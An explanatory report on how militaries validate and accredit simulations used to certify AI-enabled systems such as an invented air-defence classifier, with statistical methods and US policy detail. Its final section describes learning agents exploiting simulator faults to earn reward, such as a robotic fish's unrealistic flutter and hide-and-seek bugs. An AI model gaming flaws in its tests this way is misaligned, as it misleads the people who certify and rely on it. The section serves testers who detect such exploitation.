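# Simulation Accreditation for Military AI: Testing for Coalition Operations and Degraded Communications

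## Accreditation, certification and synthetic test environments

Simulation accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a stated use. Armed forces make this decision before they use simulated results to judge a weapon, a sensor or a piece of software. They accredit a synthetic test environment, which is a simulation, or a mix of simulated and real components, in which testers try a system instead of or alongside live trials. It can be a cockpit simulator with a real pilot, or a missile's guidance computer on a bench, wired to a machine that feeds it artificial radar echoes.

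The practice exists because live trials have limits that more money alone cannot remove. US Navy safety rules keep crewed ships out of close-range trials against targets that imitate anti-ship missiles, since the targets or debris from interceptions could hit the people on board. Destroyers fire some of their self-defence missiles at close range. Defense Daily reported the view of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, a name that also covers the director's office) that the Navy needed a suitably equipped test ship. Without one, it could not gather all the live data, meaning measurements from real equipment, required to accredit its simulation of the ship's defences. The simulation therefore stands in for live trials but also depends on them, which is a persistent difficulty in this field.

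A navy may not know how well a ship can defend itself until a simulation is ready. DOT&E, in *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))*, part of its annual report for 2016, found that the assault ship USS America had some defence against older anti-ship missiles, but its performance against newer ones remained undetermined until the Navy finished a simulation test bed. Missile defence has the same problem on a larger scale. The BMDS OTA Team (2016), the operational testers of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, turned to accredited simulation because nobody could exercise the whole system under the conditions of its intended use.

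The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives more general reasons for using simulation: testers cannot obtain some threats, some missions are too large or too dangerous to stage, and friendly forces may be unavailable. Friendly forces are often unavailable in coalition work, because an ally has little reason to lend a squadron for a month of another country's software tests.

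### The running example

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence unit runs software that takes in radar tracks, which are the computer's running estimates of where each object is and how it is moving. A learned classifier labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown, using a rule it derived from recorded examples rather than one an engineer wrote. The software may recommend an engagement based on the label, and a human operator decides whether to fire.

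The unit operates alongside the forces of three allied nations. Their aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge with a reply that is evidence the aircraft is friendly. The unit also receives tracks and identities from its allies over a data link. When the link drops, as it sometimes does, the classifier relies almost entirely on its own radar and any IFF replies it receives.

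The software's errors have different consequences. A hostile aircraft labeled friendly may reach its target, while a friendly helicopter labeled hostile may be shot down by an operator on its own side who had only seconds to question the label.

### Kinds of simulation and kinds of test

*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024) classifies test environments as live, virtual or constructive. In a live environment, real people operate real systems. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated systems, and in a constructive one, the people are simulated too. A live trial of the air-defence unit would put its operators at their own radar while allied aircraft fly past. A virtual trial would seat them at consoles showing simulated aircraft. A constructive trial would simulate everything, including the operators' decisions, and could repeat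 the engagement thousands of times overnight. Testers often combine the three.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing spans the categories of this scheme. Testers feed a real component simulated inputs so that it behaves as if it were in the field. *The Utility of Advanced Distributed Simulation for Electronic Warfare Systems Testing* describes a US project that put both a digital model of a jammer and the actual jammer hardware into the same simulated environment and got valid results from each. The engineers had to work hard on the delay in the links between simulators, because real hardware reacts in real time even when a computer elsewhere is slow. They met their objective in more than 95% of the runs. An equivalent test of the unit's classifier would feed synthetic radar signals to the real processor running the real program.

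Armed forces also distinguish tests by their purpose. Developmental testing checks whether a design works as its engineers specified and aims to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Operational testing assesses whether ordinary troops can carry out their mission with the finished system under realistic combat conditions. Under Department of Defense rules, the manufacturer's staff may take part in an operational test only to the extent that they would help run or maintain the system in a real deployment. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental tests, and DOT&E oversees operational ones.

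On paper, operational testing already covers allies and degraded communications. The rules call for testers to examine how well US systems and partner nations share and interpret information, and what happens to a mission when that exchange degrades. Testers may use simulation where they cannot produce these conditions live. Runs whose results count in the official evaluation are called runs for record.

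### Verification, validation, accreditation and certification

Verification checks that a simulation matches its specification. If the specification has the unit's radar sweep the sky every four seconds, a verifier confirms that the simulated radar does so. Validation checks how closely the simulation's results match the real world for a stated use. For example, testers might fly a real helicopter past a real radar and compare the recorded track with the simulated one. A simulation can pass verification but fail validation if its specification describes the real radar inaccurately.

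Accreditation is the decision that follows. In *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Department of Defense ties it to a specific intended use, which is a detailed statement of the kind of problem the user wants to solve, how the user will apply the simulation, and the kind of output it will produce. For the classifier, the intended use might be to estimate, for a fielding decision, how often the software mislabels allied helicopters at low altitude with the data link working, based on repeated runs with the real program in the loop. Using the simulation to study fast jets or a lost link would require a separate or broader accreditation. For simulations that support operational testing, the armed service's operational test agency makes the accreditation decision after the simulation has been validated in the relevant part of the operational envelope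 (the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work).

Certification is the official decision that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. The term can be confused with accreditation, because the Department of Defense defines accreditation as an "official certification" that a simulation is acceptable.

An American programme also rarely has just one certificate. It may need separate ones for safety, airworthiness and interoperability, and its manager works out which apply. Software that trades data with organisations outside its own service, as the air-defence software would, needs an interoperability certificate from the Joint Interoperability Test Command before it goes into the field. Operational evaluators judge whether the system is effective in combat, and officials then use their findings when deciding on production and fielding.

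### A good simulation and a bad result

Suppose the test agency has accredited a simulation for the helicopter question. Simulated and real tracks agreed closely enough during validation, and nobody disputes the decision. The testers now make 2,000 runs for record, and the requirement allows the classifier to label a friendly helicopter hostile in at most 1% of them, or 20 runs. It does so in 90 runs, or 4.5%, so the software fails, but the accreditation still stands. (These figures, like the unit, are invented.) The accreditation makes the failure believable, because the manufacturer could have blamed an unaccredited simulator for the result, and might have been right.

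The certifying official could refuse certification even after a perfect score in the same simulation, for instance because the requirement also covers jets, which are outside the accreditation.

The F-35 fighter is a real example of the same separation, though without a public failure. Part of its operational test took place in the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots fly simulated F-35s against dense enemy defences. The Air Force Test Center, in *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*, reported the accreditation before the verdict on the aircraft, which was to come from an analysis of the simulated results together with open-air flights. DOT&E, in the 2023 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, reported that the programme declared the environment ready in September 2023, on the test agency's accreditation recommendation, with 65 known deficiencies against its requirements still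 open. The 64 trials began and ended that same month. Evidently a simulation can be accepted with known faults, provided someone formally approves them as tolerable for the intended use.

The aircraft itself was judged later, by different people. DOT&E's 2024 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the office issued its combined evaluation in a classified report in February 2024, and that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment approved full-rate production in March. Outsiders therefore know that the simulation was accepted and that production went ahead, but not how well the aircraft did in the simulated trials.

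### Security accreditation and Project Gatekeeper

In military computing, "accreditation" also means permission to run software on a network, formally called authority to operate. An official assesses the security risk of putting a program on a military network and decides whether to accept that risk.

The two meanings are easy to confuse at the moment because of Project Gatekeeper, which the US Army launched on 23 October 2026. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) described it as a way to speed up "the software accreditation process" for commercial vendors. A vendor submits code to an Army platform, which scans it for vulnerabilities, checks it against security requirements, recommends repairs and produces standard documents for the official who will decide (MeriTalk, *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software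 Cyber Reviews*). The Army says an evaluation that used to take months, six to eight or longer for some vendors, can now take minutes.

Before the launch, MeriTalk reported in *Army to Launch AI-Powered Project Gatekeeper This Week* that government officials would keep final authority over approvals and risk acceptance, and that a vendor must first find an Army customer who needs the product. AI models are to take on more of the checking, but they were not yet in place on 20 November. Harper (2026), in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*, reported that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, expected them in the next quarter, with OpenAI as the partner for the first phase. Chiulli was also seeking reciprocity with the other military departments so that they would not have to build their own systems.

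Chiulli described the approval as a green check mark for code that is "good enough for our networks", which fairly describes its scope. The air-defence classifier could earn the check mark because it has no known vulnerability, yet still label every allied helicopter hostile. A far more accurate classifier could be refused over one outdated software library. Gatekeeper runs the vendor's program in isolated test environments to check it against network security standards. Unlike synthetic test environments, these do not simulate aircraft or jammed data links.

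Test organisations also need authorities to operate for their own tools, which adds to the confusion. The U.S. Army announced in *ATEC Data Mesh achieves authority to operate at DoD Impact Level 6* that its Test and Evaluation Command had obtained one in February 2025 for a platform that pools test data. The command may now store and analyse secret data there, but the authorisation does not show whether any simulation that feeds the platform resembles the real world.

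### The argument in six premises

This section examines the claim that accredited simulations can support certifying AI-enabled systems, such as the air-defence software, for service beside allied forces and with failing communications. The simulations would supplement live trials by providing evidence that those trials cannot. The Department of Defense treats runs for record as an addition to live data, and the F-35's evaluators used simulated and open-air results together.

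The full conclusion depends on all six premises. If one holds only in part, the argument supports at most a narrower certificate, perhaps one for national operations with a working communications link. In the premises about platforms and communications, "cover" refers to coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions, or of combinations of conditions, that the tests include.

1. The simulation agrees with reality closely enough for the stated use.
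2. The classifier behaves in the simulation as it will behave in the field.
3. The tests cover the platforms that the software will meet, including non-standard ones, which are missing from its reference data or carry modifications that change their signature (what they look like to a sensor).
4. The tests cover the communications conditions that the unit will face, including links that are slow, intermittent, limited in capacity, jammed or absent.
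5. The testers can afford enough runs at the fidelity they need, fidelity being how closely the simulation reproduces the features of reality that affect the result.
6. An authority competent to certify the software accepts the result, and so do the allies who will operate beside it.

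## How a simulation is validated and accredited

The argument's first premise is that the simulation matches reality closely enough for the stated use. In the United States, Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, in force since December 2024, sets out how to show this before an operational test. The manual applies whenever simulated results for record replace live data that the evaluators would otherwise need.

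### How the rules developed

The Department's general instruction on accreditation, number 5000.61, goes back at least to April 1996. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2003) replaced the 1996 text, another version followed in 2009, and the current one dates from September 2024. In the 2009 version, the Department of Defense left the rules for operational and live-fire tests to DOT&E. (Live-fire tests examine how much damage a system inflicts or survives.)

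In March 2016, J. Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, tightened those rules in *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation*, a memorandum to the heads of the test agencies. He described several accreditations based on comparing live and simulated data by eye and judging them "close enough", and he asked for formal statistical tests wherever possible. He also called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate from a validated region to one where the main physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly.

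The 2024 manual replaced the memorandum. Validators must now quantify uncertainty even when they have no live data to compare against. They also may not validate a simulation with data used to build it, a rule the memorandum did not include. The Department has become more accommodating about extrapolation. The manual lists substitutes for live data, whereas Gilmore had mostly given warnings.

In May 2025 the Pentagon added its *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), which explains the statistical methods but does not require any of them. The manual had not been amended as of April 2025, nor had the instruction as of November 2025.

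### Intended use, acceptability criteria and the validation plan

The programme manager first sets up a working group of testers, simulation developers and the officials who will accredit the simulation. The group decides the simulation's intended use, which for the air-defence unit is to answer the question about low-flying allied helicopters.

The test agency then writes an accreditation plan stating how closely simulated and live results must agree and how much uncertainty it will accept. The Department of Defense requires this plan at the start of the process. Otherwise, an agency could wait until it had compared the results and then choose a tolerance that the simulation already met.

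In its guidebook, the Department of Defense advises against comparing the outcomes of whole missions or the ratio of forces left after a battle, because such results are very uncertain and hard to estimate from live trials. Narrower measures work better, such as the range at which a threat detects an aircraft. For the classifier, testers could compare the share of correct labels.

The criterion must also state how large a difference matters. In an example from the guidebook, a new missile counts as an improvement only if its average miss distance is at least 5 metres shorter than the old one's. With enough data, a statistical test would detect even an unimportant gain of 1 metre. A difference can therefore be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, and still be too small to matter. In the air-defence example, the criterion is that the real share of correct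 labels must be less than ten percentage points below the simulated share.

The official responsible for the simulation writes a separate validation plan. Its outline comes from MIL-STD-3022, a 2008 military standard with templates for an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a matching report for each. The Department of Defense's general instruction only recommends the templates, but the manual requires validation plans for operational tests to follow the outline. The plan must cover version control, the measures for the comparison, the statistical methods and the specific test points. It must also state how much of the operational envelope the live data will cover, and what other evidence could cover the rest.

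The plan must describe any condition that the testers will hold constant, or that the simulation leaves out, if it might significantly affect the results. For example, the air-defence simulation might leave out the flicker that turning rotor blades add to a radar echo. A classifier could well use that flicker to tell a helicopter from a slow aeroplane, so anyone who later relies on the accreditation would want to know it was missing. For programmes under its oversight, DOT&E must receive the final plan at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record.

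### Choosing what to simulate and what to fly

Validators need results from matching conditions in the simulation and in real flight. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommends designed experiments, in which testers use a statistical scheme to choose those conditions before collecting any data.

Simulated runs usually take few resources, so testers can do many of them. If the simulation is deterministic, the same inputs always give the same output, and repeating a run adds no information. Testers then use a space-filling design, which spreads the runs across the envelope so that no large region goes untested.

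A common way to spread simulation runs across test conditions is the Latin hypercube. To place ten runs over two factors, such as altitude and range, testers divide each factor into ten bands to form a grid, then place the runs so that every row and column contains exactly one. Ten runs along the diagonal would satisfy this rule, but they would pair every high altitude with a long range and leave two corners of the grid empty. To avoid this, testers also make the smallest distance between any two runs as large as they can.

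Helicopter types have no distance between them, so they need a variant design. In a sliced Latin hypercube, the runs for each type form a Latin hypercube, and so do all the runs together. Fast flexible filling, another design, lets testers leave out combinations that never occur, such as a helicopter flying at the speed of a jet.

The Department of Defense guidebook has a rule of thumb of ten runs for each continuous factor, multiplied by the number of combinations of categorical factors. The air-defence simulation might have four continuous factors (altitude, range, speed and angle to the radar), three helicopter types, and an IFF reply that is either present or absent. The helicopter types and IFF replies make six combinations, so the rule gives 10 × 4 × 6, or 240 runs. The Department offers the rule only as a starting point, partly because nested conditions in software can make the output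 more complicated than expected. A radar simulation with realistic noise can also give different results at the same settings, so testers would have to repeat runs to measure the spread.

Even 240 runs leave gaps, so analysts build an emulator, or metamodel, a statistical model of the simulation's output that estimates what the simulation would produce at settings nobody has run. For deterministic, continuous output, they usually use a Gaussian process, which treats settings that are close together as likely to give similar results. One common formula for that similarity is K(r) = τ² exp(−r²/λ), where r is the distance between the settings, τ² sets how much the output varies overall, and λ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The estimates are therefore more certain near an actual run than far from one. Analysts check the emulator by holding back some simulation results and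 seeing how well it predicts them.

An emulator helps testers choose flights, because it shows where a small change in altitude or range makes a large difference to the result. Pilots never fly exactly the planned conditions, so analysts can also use the emulator to estimate the simulated result for the actual conditions and compare it with the flight result. But the emulator is based only on the simulation, so it reproduces all of the simulation's errors.

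Testers plan live trials around power, the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. They can raise it by flying more, or by varying several factors at once so that each flight yields information about all of them. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a hypothetical test of a laser device that turns heat-seeking missiles away from helicopters. With five factors, about 34 runs give 80% power to detect the effect of each factor and each pair of factors. The guidebook lists 162 runs for every possible combination, although the factor levels in the text multiply to 48. The saving depends on the assumption that the effects are twice as large as the random spread in the results, and smaller effects would need more flights.

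Besides data from dedicated trials, validators may use live data from the manufacturer's tests, developmental tests, training or combat, provided the conditions match. Under the Department of Defense manual, they may not validate a simulation with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. Agreement with those data would prove little, because the engineers had already adjusted the simulation to match them.

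This rule is in tension with another part of the same manual, which calls for repeated prediction, testing and refinement, because a flight used to refine the simulation can't also be used to validate it. If the allies provide 20 helicopter flights and the engineers use 12 of them to correct the simulated echo, only eight remain for validation. Even if the classifier labelled all eight correctly, a true accuracy as low as 63% would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

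### Seventeen correct labels in twenty flights

Now suppose the engineers used none of the 20 flights, so all of them are available for the comparison. The simulation predicts that the classifier will label 95% of the helicopters correctly. In the live trials, the classifier labels 17 of 20 correctly, or 85%.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 runs from about 62% to about 97%. ("Exact" means that it is calculated from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of successes, rather than from an approximation.) Roughly, these are the true rates that the 20 flights do not rule out. The trials neither refute nor confirm the simulation, because the interval includes both the simulation's 95% and a rate of 70%, at which the software would mislabel three in every ten friendly helicopters.

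A significance test leads to the same conclusion. If the true rate were 95%, 17 or fewer correct labels would occur in about 7.5% of such trials. Analysts conventionally reject a prediction when that figure is below 5%, so they would not reject this one.

That convention favours the simulation, because the usual test assumes that model and reality agree and looks for evidence that they don't. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that such a test can never prove agreement. In one of the guidebook's examples, a simulation succeeds in 8 of 22 runs, the real system succeeds in 1 of 4 trials, and the test finds no evidence that the simulation is invalid. With only four trials, the analysts would have rejected the simulation only if the real system had succeeded in all of them. A programme that runs fewer real trials is therefore more likely to keep a bad simulation.

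Power analysis is the remedy, if testers do it before they fly. Suppose they want an 80% chance of noticing that the true rate has fallen to 85%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 43.4,

or 44 flights. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. An exact calculation is less generous and gives 52 flights, with six or more mislabels as the point at which the testers reject the simulation. With 20 flights, they would need at least four mislabels to reject it, and they would notice a true fall to 85% only about 35% of the time.

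Testers can also use an equivalence test, in which they assume the simulation is unacceptably wrong and look for evidence that it is not. For the air-defence unit, they would assume that the true rate is 85% or lower, at least ten percentage points below the prediction. About 60 flights with at most four mislabels would be enough to reject that assumption, and a simulation that is exactly right would pass about 82% of the time. This approach suits accreditation better because the agency needs a reason to trust the simulation. However, it requires more flights, and a shortage of flights counts against the simulation.

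A trial can need fewer flights if analysts update the result after each one and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, a method the mathematician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. The US Department of Defense cites a case in which this method settled a question about a failure rate after 11 runs, where a test of fixed size needed 50. With the air-defence unit's figures (95% against 85%, and the same 5% and 80%), three mislabels within the first seven flights would end the trial against the simulation, and 15 correct labels in a row would end it in the simulation's favour. If neither happened, 17 correct out of 20 would leave the trial undecided, and flying would continue. The method may suit coalition trials badly, because an ally would have to keep its helicopters available without knowing for how long.

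A pooled percentage also doesn't show where the errors occurred. Suppose the simulation predicts 99% correct labels at short range and 91% at long range, which averages 95% over ten flights at each. If the flights produce three wrong labels, the total is 17 correct out of 20 wherever the errors occur. Three errors at long range would be barely consistent with the simulation, which gives about a 5% chance of three or more there. Three at short range would mean the simulation is almost certainly wrong, because it gives only about a one in 9,000 chance of three or more there.

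The guidebook has several methods for comparing predictions of this kind with pass-or-fail results. Some measure calibration, which is whether events with a predicted probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time, and others measure discrimination, which is whether successes cluster where the simulation predicted them. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between each predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. The Department of Defense treats scores above 0.25 as no better than flipping a coin, but that threshold is very easy to meet when most trials succeed. A prediction of 95% for each of the 20 flights scores about 0.14, while a guess of 85% for every flight would have scored slightly better, at 0.13.

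Testers could learn more from each flight by comparing the classifier's internal score, if it has one, as well as its label, because a continuous score distinguishes a near miss from a gross error. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of such scores by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. However, 20 live flights is a small sample for any method. With 2,000 simulated scores and 20 live ones, the gap has to exceed about 30 percentage points before the test rejects agreement at the 5% level.

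### Random and systematic error

Validators must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results, which the Department of Defense divides into statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects, such as radar noise, and shrinks with more runs. Systematic uncertainty comes from an error that stays the same in every run, so more runs do not reduce it.

If 2,000 simulation runs give 95% correct labels, the statistical margin is about one percentage point either way. But if the simulated echoes are cleaner than real ones, the real rate might be 87%. Increasing the number of runs to 200,000 would shrink the margin to a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be about 95%. Live trials also have systematic errors. If a system labels targets correctly on 17 of 20 flights, all in dry weather over one flat range, the confidence interval does not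 account for how the conditions at that range affected the result.

Sometimes testers know only the range in which a value lies, such as how strongly an ally's new rotor blades reflect radar. Picking a middle value would hide this uncertainty, so the Department of Defense recommends nested sampling. Analysts fix one value from the range, make many runs with random noise, and record the distribution of results. They repeat this for other values across the range and plot all the distributions together. The outer edges form a probability box, which the analysts widen by the disagreement between the simulation and live data. An official might learn from the box that the share of correct labels lies between 84% and 96%, and that current knowledge doesn't justify choosing a single figure in that range.

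The kind of interval matters as well. The guidebook has an invented example of a missile warning system that must pass each threat to a tracking device in less than 500 milliseconds, at least 99% of the time. Analysts calculate three upper limits for each test condition:

| Upper limit | What it covers | Conditions above 500 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit | The true average | 2 |
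| Prediction limit | The next single result | 3 |
| Tolerance limit | 99% of all results | 4 |

Only the tolerance limit shows whether the system meets the requirement. If the report had given only confidence limits, the system would have passed under two conditions in which it is too slow too often. The same mistake is easy to make with a classifier when the requirement applies to each type of helicopter but the report gives only the average performance across all flights.

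### The accreditation decision and the runs for record

The test agency uses the validation report to decide whether to accredit the simulation, and records its decision in an accreditation report. Both reports must include the assumptions, limitations, live data and estimated uncertainty, and explain how much that uncertainty matters for the intended use. The agency must also certify in a readiness review that the simulation is fit for the runs for record.

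Accreditation holds only for the part of the operational envelope where validators have finished their work. Even a simulation with a long record needs a new accreditation for a new use, though the validation may take less time because validators can concentrate on what has changed.

Gilmore's memorandum set out the choices for an agency whose evidence falls short, as it does with 17 out of 20. The agency could leave the simulation unused and consider whether its engineers can repair it, or it could collect the missing data. DOT&E also allowed the results into the evaluation with a clear warning about the areas without sufficient validation, and asked testers to consider more live trials. For the air-defence unit, more flights are the obvious answer. If the allies can't offer any, the warning has to be clear even to an official who reads only the summary.

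For programmes under DOT&E's oversight, the simulation must be accredited before the runs for record, unless DOT&E approves a waiver. The manual gives no criteria for granting one. Even with a waiver, DOT&E independently analyses both the validation and the runs for record before deciding how to use the results, so it doesn't have to accept them. But a waiver removes a safeguard, because an agency that accredits a simulation after the runs already knows whether the system passed, and may judge the simulation more leniently if it likes the result.

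After accreditation, validation reports must still track how well the simulation agrees with new live data, and engineers are supposed to use those data to improve it. The manual has no procedure for withdrawing an accreditation that later flights contradict, so withdrawal depends largely on whether someone at the test agency or DOT&E reviews the accreditation again.

### Where no live data exist

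Suppose that the allied helicopters flew no lower than 150 metres during the trials, for safety, but will fly at 30 metres in combat. The validators would then have no live data for flight at 30 metres, the condition that matters most. According to the Department of Defense, missing live data may in some instances prevent accreditation. The word "may" lets the agency rely on other evidence, and the manual describes several kinds.

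Where it applies, physical law is the best basis for extrapolating from measured conditions to untested ones. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so at twice the range the echo is one sixteenth as strong. Engineers who have measured it at 20 kilometres can calculate it at 40 with some confidence, as long as nothing else changes. But when a helicopter flies 30 metres above the ground, the radar also receives echoes from trees and buildings, hills hide the helicopter for seconds at a time, and part of the signal reflects off the ground. Physicists understand each of these effects, but the result depends on the particular terrain. The calculation also does not predict which label a learned classifier will give a faint, broken echo.

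Validators may also break the simulation into parts, check each part separately and then check the connections. They could measure the radar's antenna in a laboratory, record real ground echoes with no helicopter present, and test the tracking software on both. This covers some of the gap at 30 metres with real measurements. However, the whole simulation can fail even if every part passes. For example, tracking software that smooths a noisy signal as intended might also erase the rotor flicker that the classifier needs. In its earlier guidance on test plans, DOT&E considered it more important to show that the combined parts represent the real system than to validate each one. That is difficult here because the validators lack live data from the whole system. The problem grows when they join models that different organisations have accredited separately.

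Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and watching the output. Testers could lower the simulated helicopter from 150 metres to 30 and see whether the labels change. If they change sharply, the testers cannot assume that the results at 150 metres carry over. If they barely change, the real labels may be just as stable, or the simulation may lack the ground echoes that would have changed them. Sensitivity analysis is therefore useful for finding where extrapolation is risky, but it cannot reliably show that extrapolation is safe. A comparison with a more detailed simulation has a similar limit, because two simulations that share an assumption will agree whether or not the assumption is true.

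Experts reviewing the results can recognise impossible ones, such as a radar that tracks a helicopter through a hill. They are less reliable at estimating rates. A radar engineer may know that performance gets worse near the ground without knowing whether it falls to 90% or to 60%. Gilmore accepted expert review as useful, but not as adequate validation by itself. Testers may have little else for future enemy weapons, and the Department of Defense then asks them to obtain the judgements by rigorous methods and document the reasons. The manual also permits rough numerical estimates of the uncertainty where no better ones are available. Such an estimate can show whether the error is closer to two points or to twenty, but it adds no evidence about the real system.

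The guidebook's Model Validation Levels rank most of these sources on a scale from 0 to 9. A simulation's level combines how well it agrees with its reference, how trustworthy that reference is, and how much of the intended use the comparison covers. Expert judgement counts as a level 1 reference, predictions from physics as level 2, and laboratory data on single components as level 3. Laboratory data on joined components counts as level 4, hardware-in-the-loop data as level 6, live tests of the finished system as level 8, and real operations as level 9. A simulation can never score higher than its best reference. The scale rightly omits sensitivity analysis, which involves no reference outside the simulation.

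The order is open to dispute. Well-tested physics is probably better evidence of an echo's strength at twice the range than a bench test of a component. But the order is about right for the helicopters at 30 metres. Physics and laboratory measurements could support a narrow accreditation covering only whether the radar detects helicopters at that height. The agency should probably refuse to accredit the simulation for the share of correct labels, because none of the substitutes tests the system whose behaviour is in doubt. A few flights at 60 metres would help more than any substitute, because they would show whether the simulation's errors grow as the helicopters descend.

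## Why systems that learn are harder to certify in simulation

The argument's second premise is that the classifier behaves in the simulation as it will in the field. Validating the simulation doesn't guarantee this, even if its echoes, tracks and timing all match live data within the agreed tolerance, because validators compare only the features they think to check.

In conventional software, engineers choose the inputs to each rule, so validators usually know what a simulation has to get right. If a rule for recognising helicopters uses speed and altitude, they can check that the simulation represents both accurately. Simulated background noise that is slightly too smooth won't change the label, because the rule doesn't use it. A learned classifier can use any pattern that went with the right answer in its training examples. Its developers can't fully list the patterns it uses, so validators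 don't know which features of the simulation have to be accurate.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes unknown features missing from a simulation as "particularly dangerous" for learned models, which may react to details that people and traditional algorithms ignore. Small timing errors in sensor inputs can have the same effect. The Department advises testers to run the system's actual software in real time on its intended processors, because any other setup may miss important failures. This removes one source of error but does not make the simulated inputs more accurate.

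### Simulation artefacts

An artefact is a feature of simulated data that has no counterpart in reality. Suppose the developers of the air-defence classifier had few recordings of allied helicopters and simulated the rest, but used real recordings for hostile tracks. If simulated noise is a little smoother than real noise, the classifier could score almost perfectly in training by learning that smooth noise means friendly. An engineer comparing a simulated track with a real one on a screen would probably not notice the difference.

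The classifier would then perform excellently in the simulated test, because every friendly helicopter in it has smooth noise. In the field, real allied helicopters would produce rough noise and the classifier would call them hostile. Testers could easily check for this by including simulated hostile aircraft, which this classifier would label friendly. They might have no reason to do so if the accreditation covered only allied helicopters.

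A classifier trained only on real recordings can have the opposite problem. If it depends on rotor flicker and the simulation leaves that out, it will do worse in simulation than in the field.

The most direct test for artefacts compares a real flight with a simulation of it. Testers record the echoes from an allied helicopter, recreate the flight in the simulation, and give the classifier both versions. Any flight that gets two different labels is worth investigating. Three such flights out of 20 would be too few for a firm statistical conclusion, but engineers could examine each pair closely. They could put the recorded noise behind the simulated echo, then the simulated noise behind the recorded echo, and see which swap changes the label.

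Testers can also train a second classifier to tell real tracks from simulated ones. If it succeeds, the two kinds of data differ in some way that the air-defence classifier might be using. If it fails, the testers have some reassurance, but another network might still find a difference.

Some misleading cues come from sources other than the simulator. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops whenever its vision software detects a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. Testing in a simulated town where only stop signs are that colour would never reveal the fault.

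### Agents that exploit a simulator's errors

Unlike a classifier, which only labels its inputs, an agent is a program that chooses actions, and those actions affect what happens next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) over many attempts to maximize a numerical reward. The algorithm can't distinguish reward earned through a sound tactic from reward earned through a fault in the simulator.

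A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide when a learning algorithm uses it to choose a policy. Suppose the algorithm tries 1,000 policies that would all score 50 in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by an independent random amount, typically about 5 points (the standard deviation). The best simulated score will then be about 66, and the winning policy will have come first only because the simulator overrated it most. Yet the errors average out to about zero over all 1,000 policies, so comparing average simulated and real scores would not reveal the problem.

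A robotic fish at ETH Zurich shows how an agent can learn behavior its simulator wasn't fitted to model. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used a simple simulator that calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant and ignores the swirling wake. The tail's speed depends on stroke size multiplied by frequency, so a 30-degree stroke once a second and a 5-degree stroke six times a second give the same simulated thrust. When the agent controlled the motor directly, it settled on a small, fast flutter, outside the range in which the researchers had fitted the fluid model to real swimming. Capping the tail's speed didn't help, because the agent made the strokes even smaller and more frequent. The researchers expect the flutter to fail in water, but they never tried it on the real fish.

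Fixing each fault as it appears may not be enough. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which agents kept finding new bugs in the physics after the researchers had fixed an earlier one. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a small walking robot for research, reports simulator exploits in the team's early experiments. Learning directly on the robot avoids these exploits but wears down the equipment, and the robot gradually wore holes in its feet.

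The air-defence unit would face this problem if its developers added an agent to decide where to point the radar next. If the simulator sometimes let the beam pass through a hill, the agent could learn to track aircraft through hills.

A simulator that matches recorded data more closely does not necessarily produce a better agent either. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied neural networks trained to simulate a four-legged robot by predicting its next movement. He fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but controllers trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The evidence is limited because it comes from one independent researcher, who used a conventional physics simulation in place of the real robot. Still, it suggests that low prediction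 error alone is not enough to justify accrediting a training simulator.

Singh also found that simulators trained to predict a single step, a fiftieth of a second, were more accurate over one step than those trained on longer sequences, but had 2.6 times as much error after two seconds. Small errors can build up, so validators should compare simulated and real behaviour over a whole engagement.

Testers can look for exploitation by logging the conditions that the finished agent uses and comparing them with the validated range. For the fish, a log of tail frequency would have shown the flutter at once. The reward is less useful as a warning, because an agent that exploits the simulator earns a high reward by definition. The Department of Defense nonetheless calls reward the natural measure of an agent's performance in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems.

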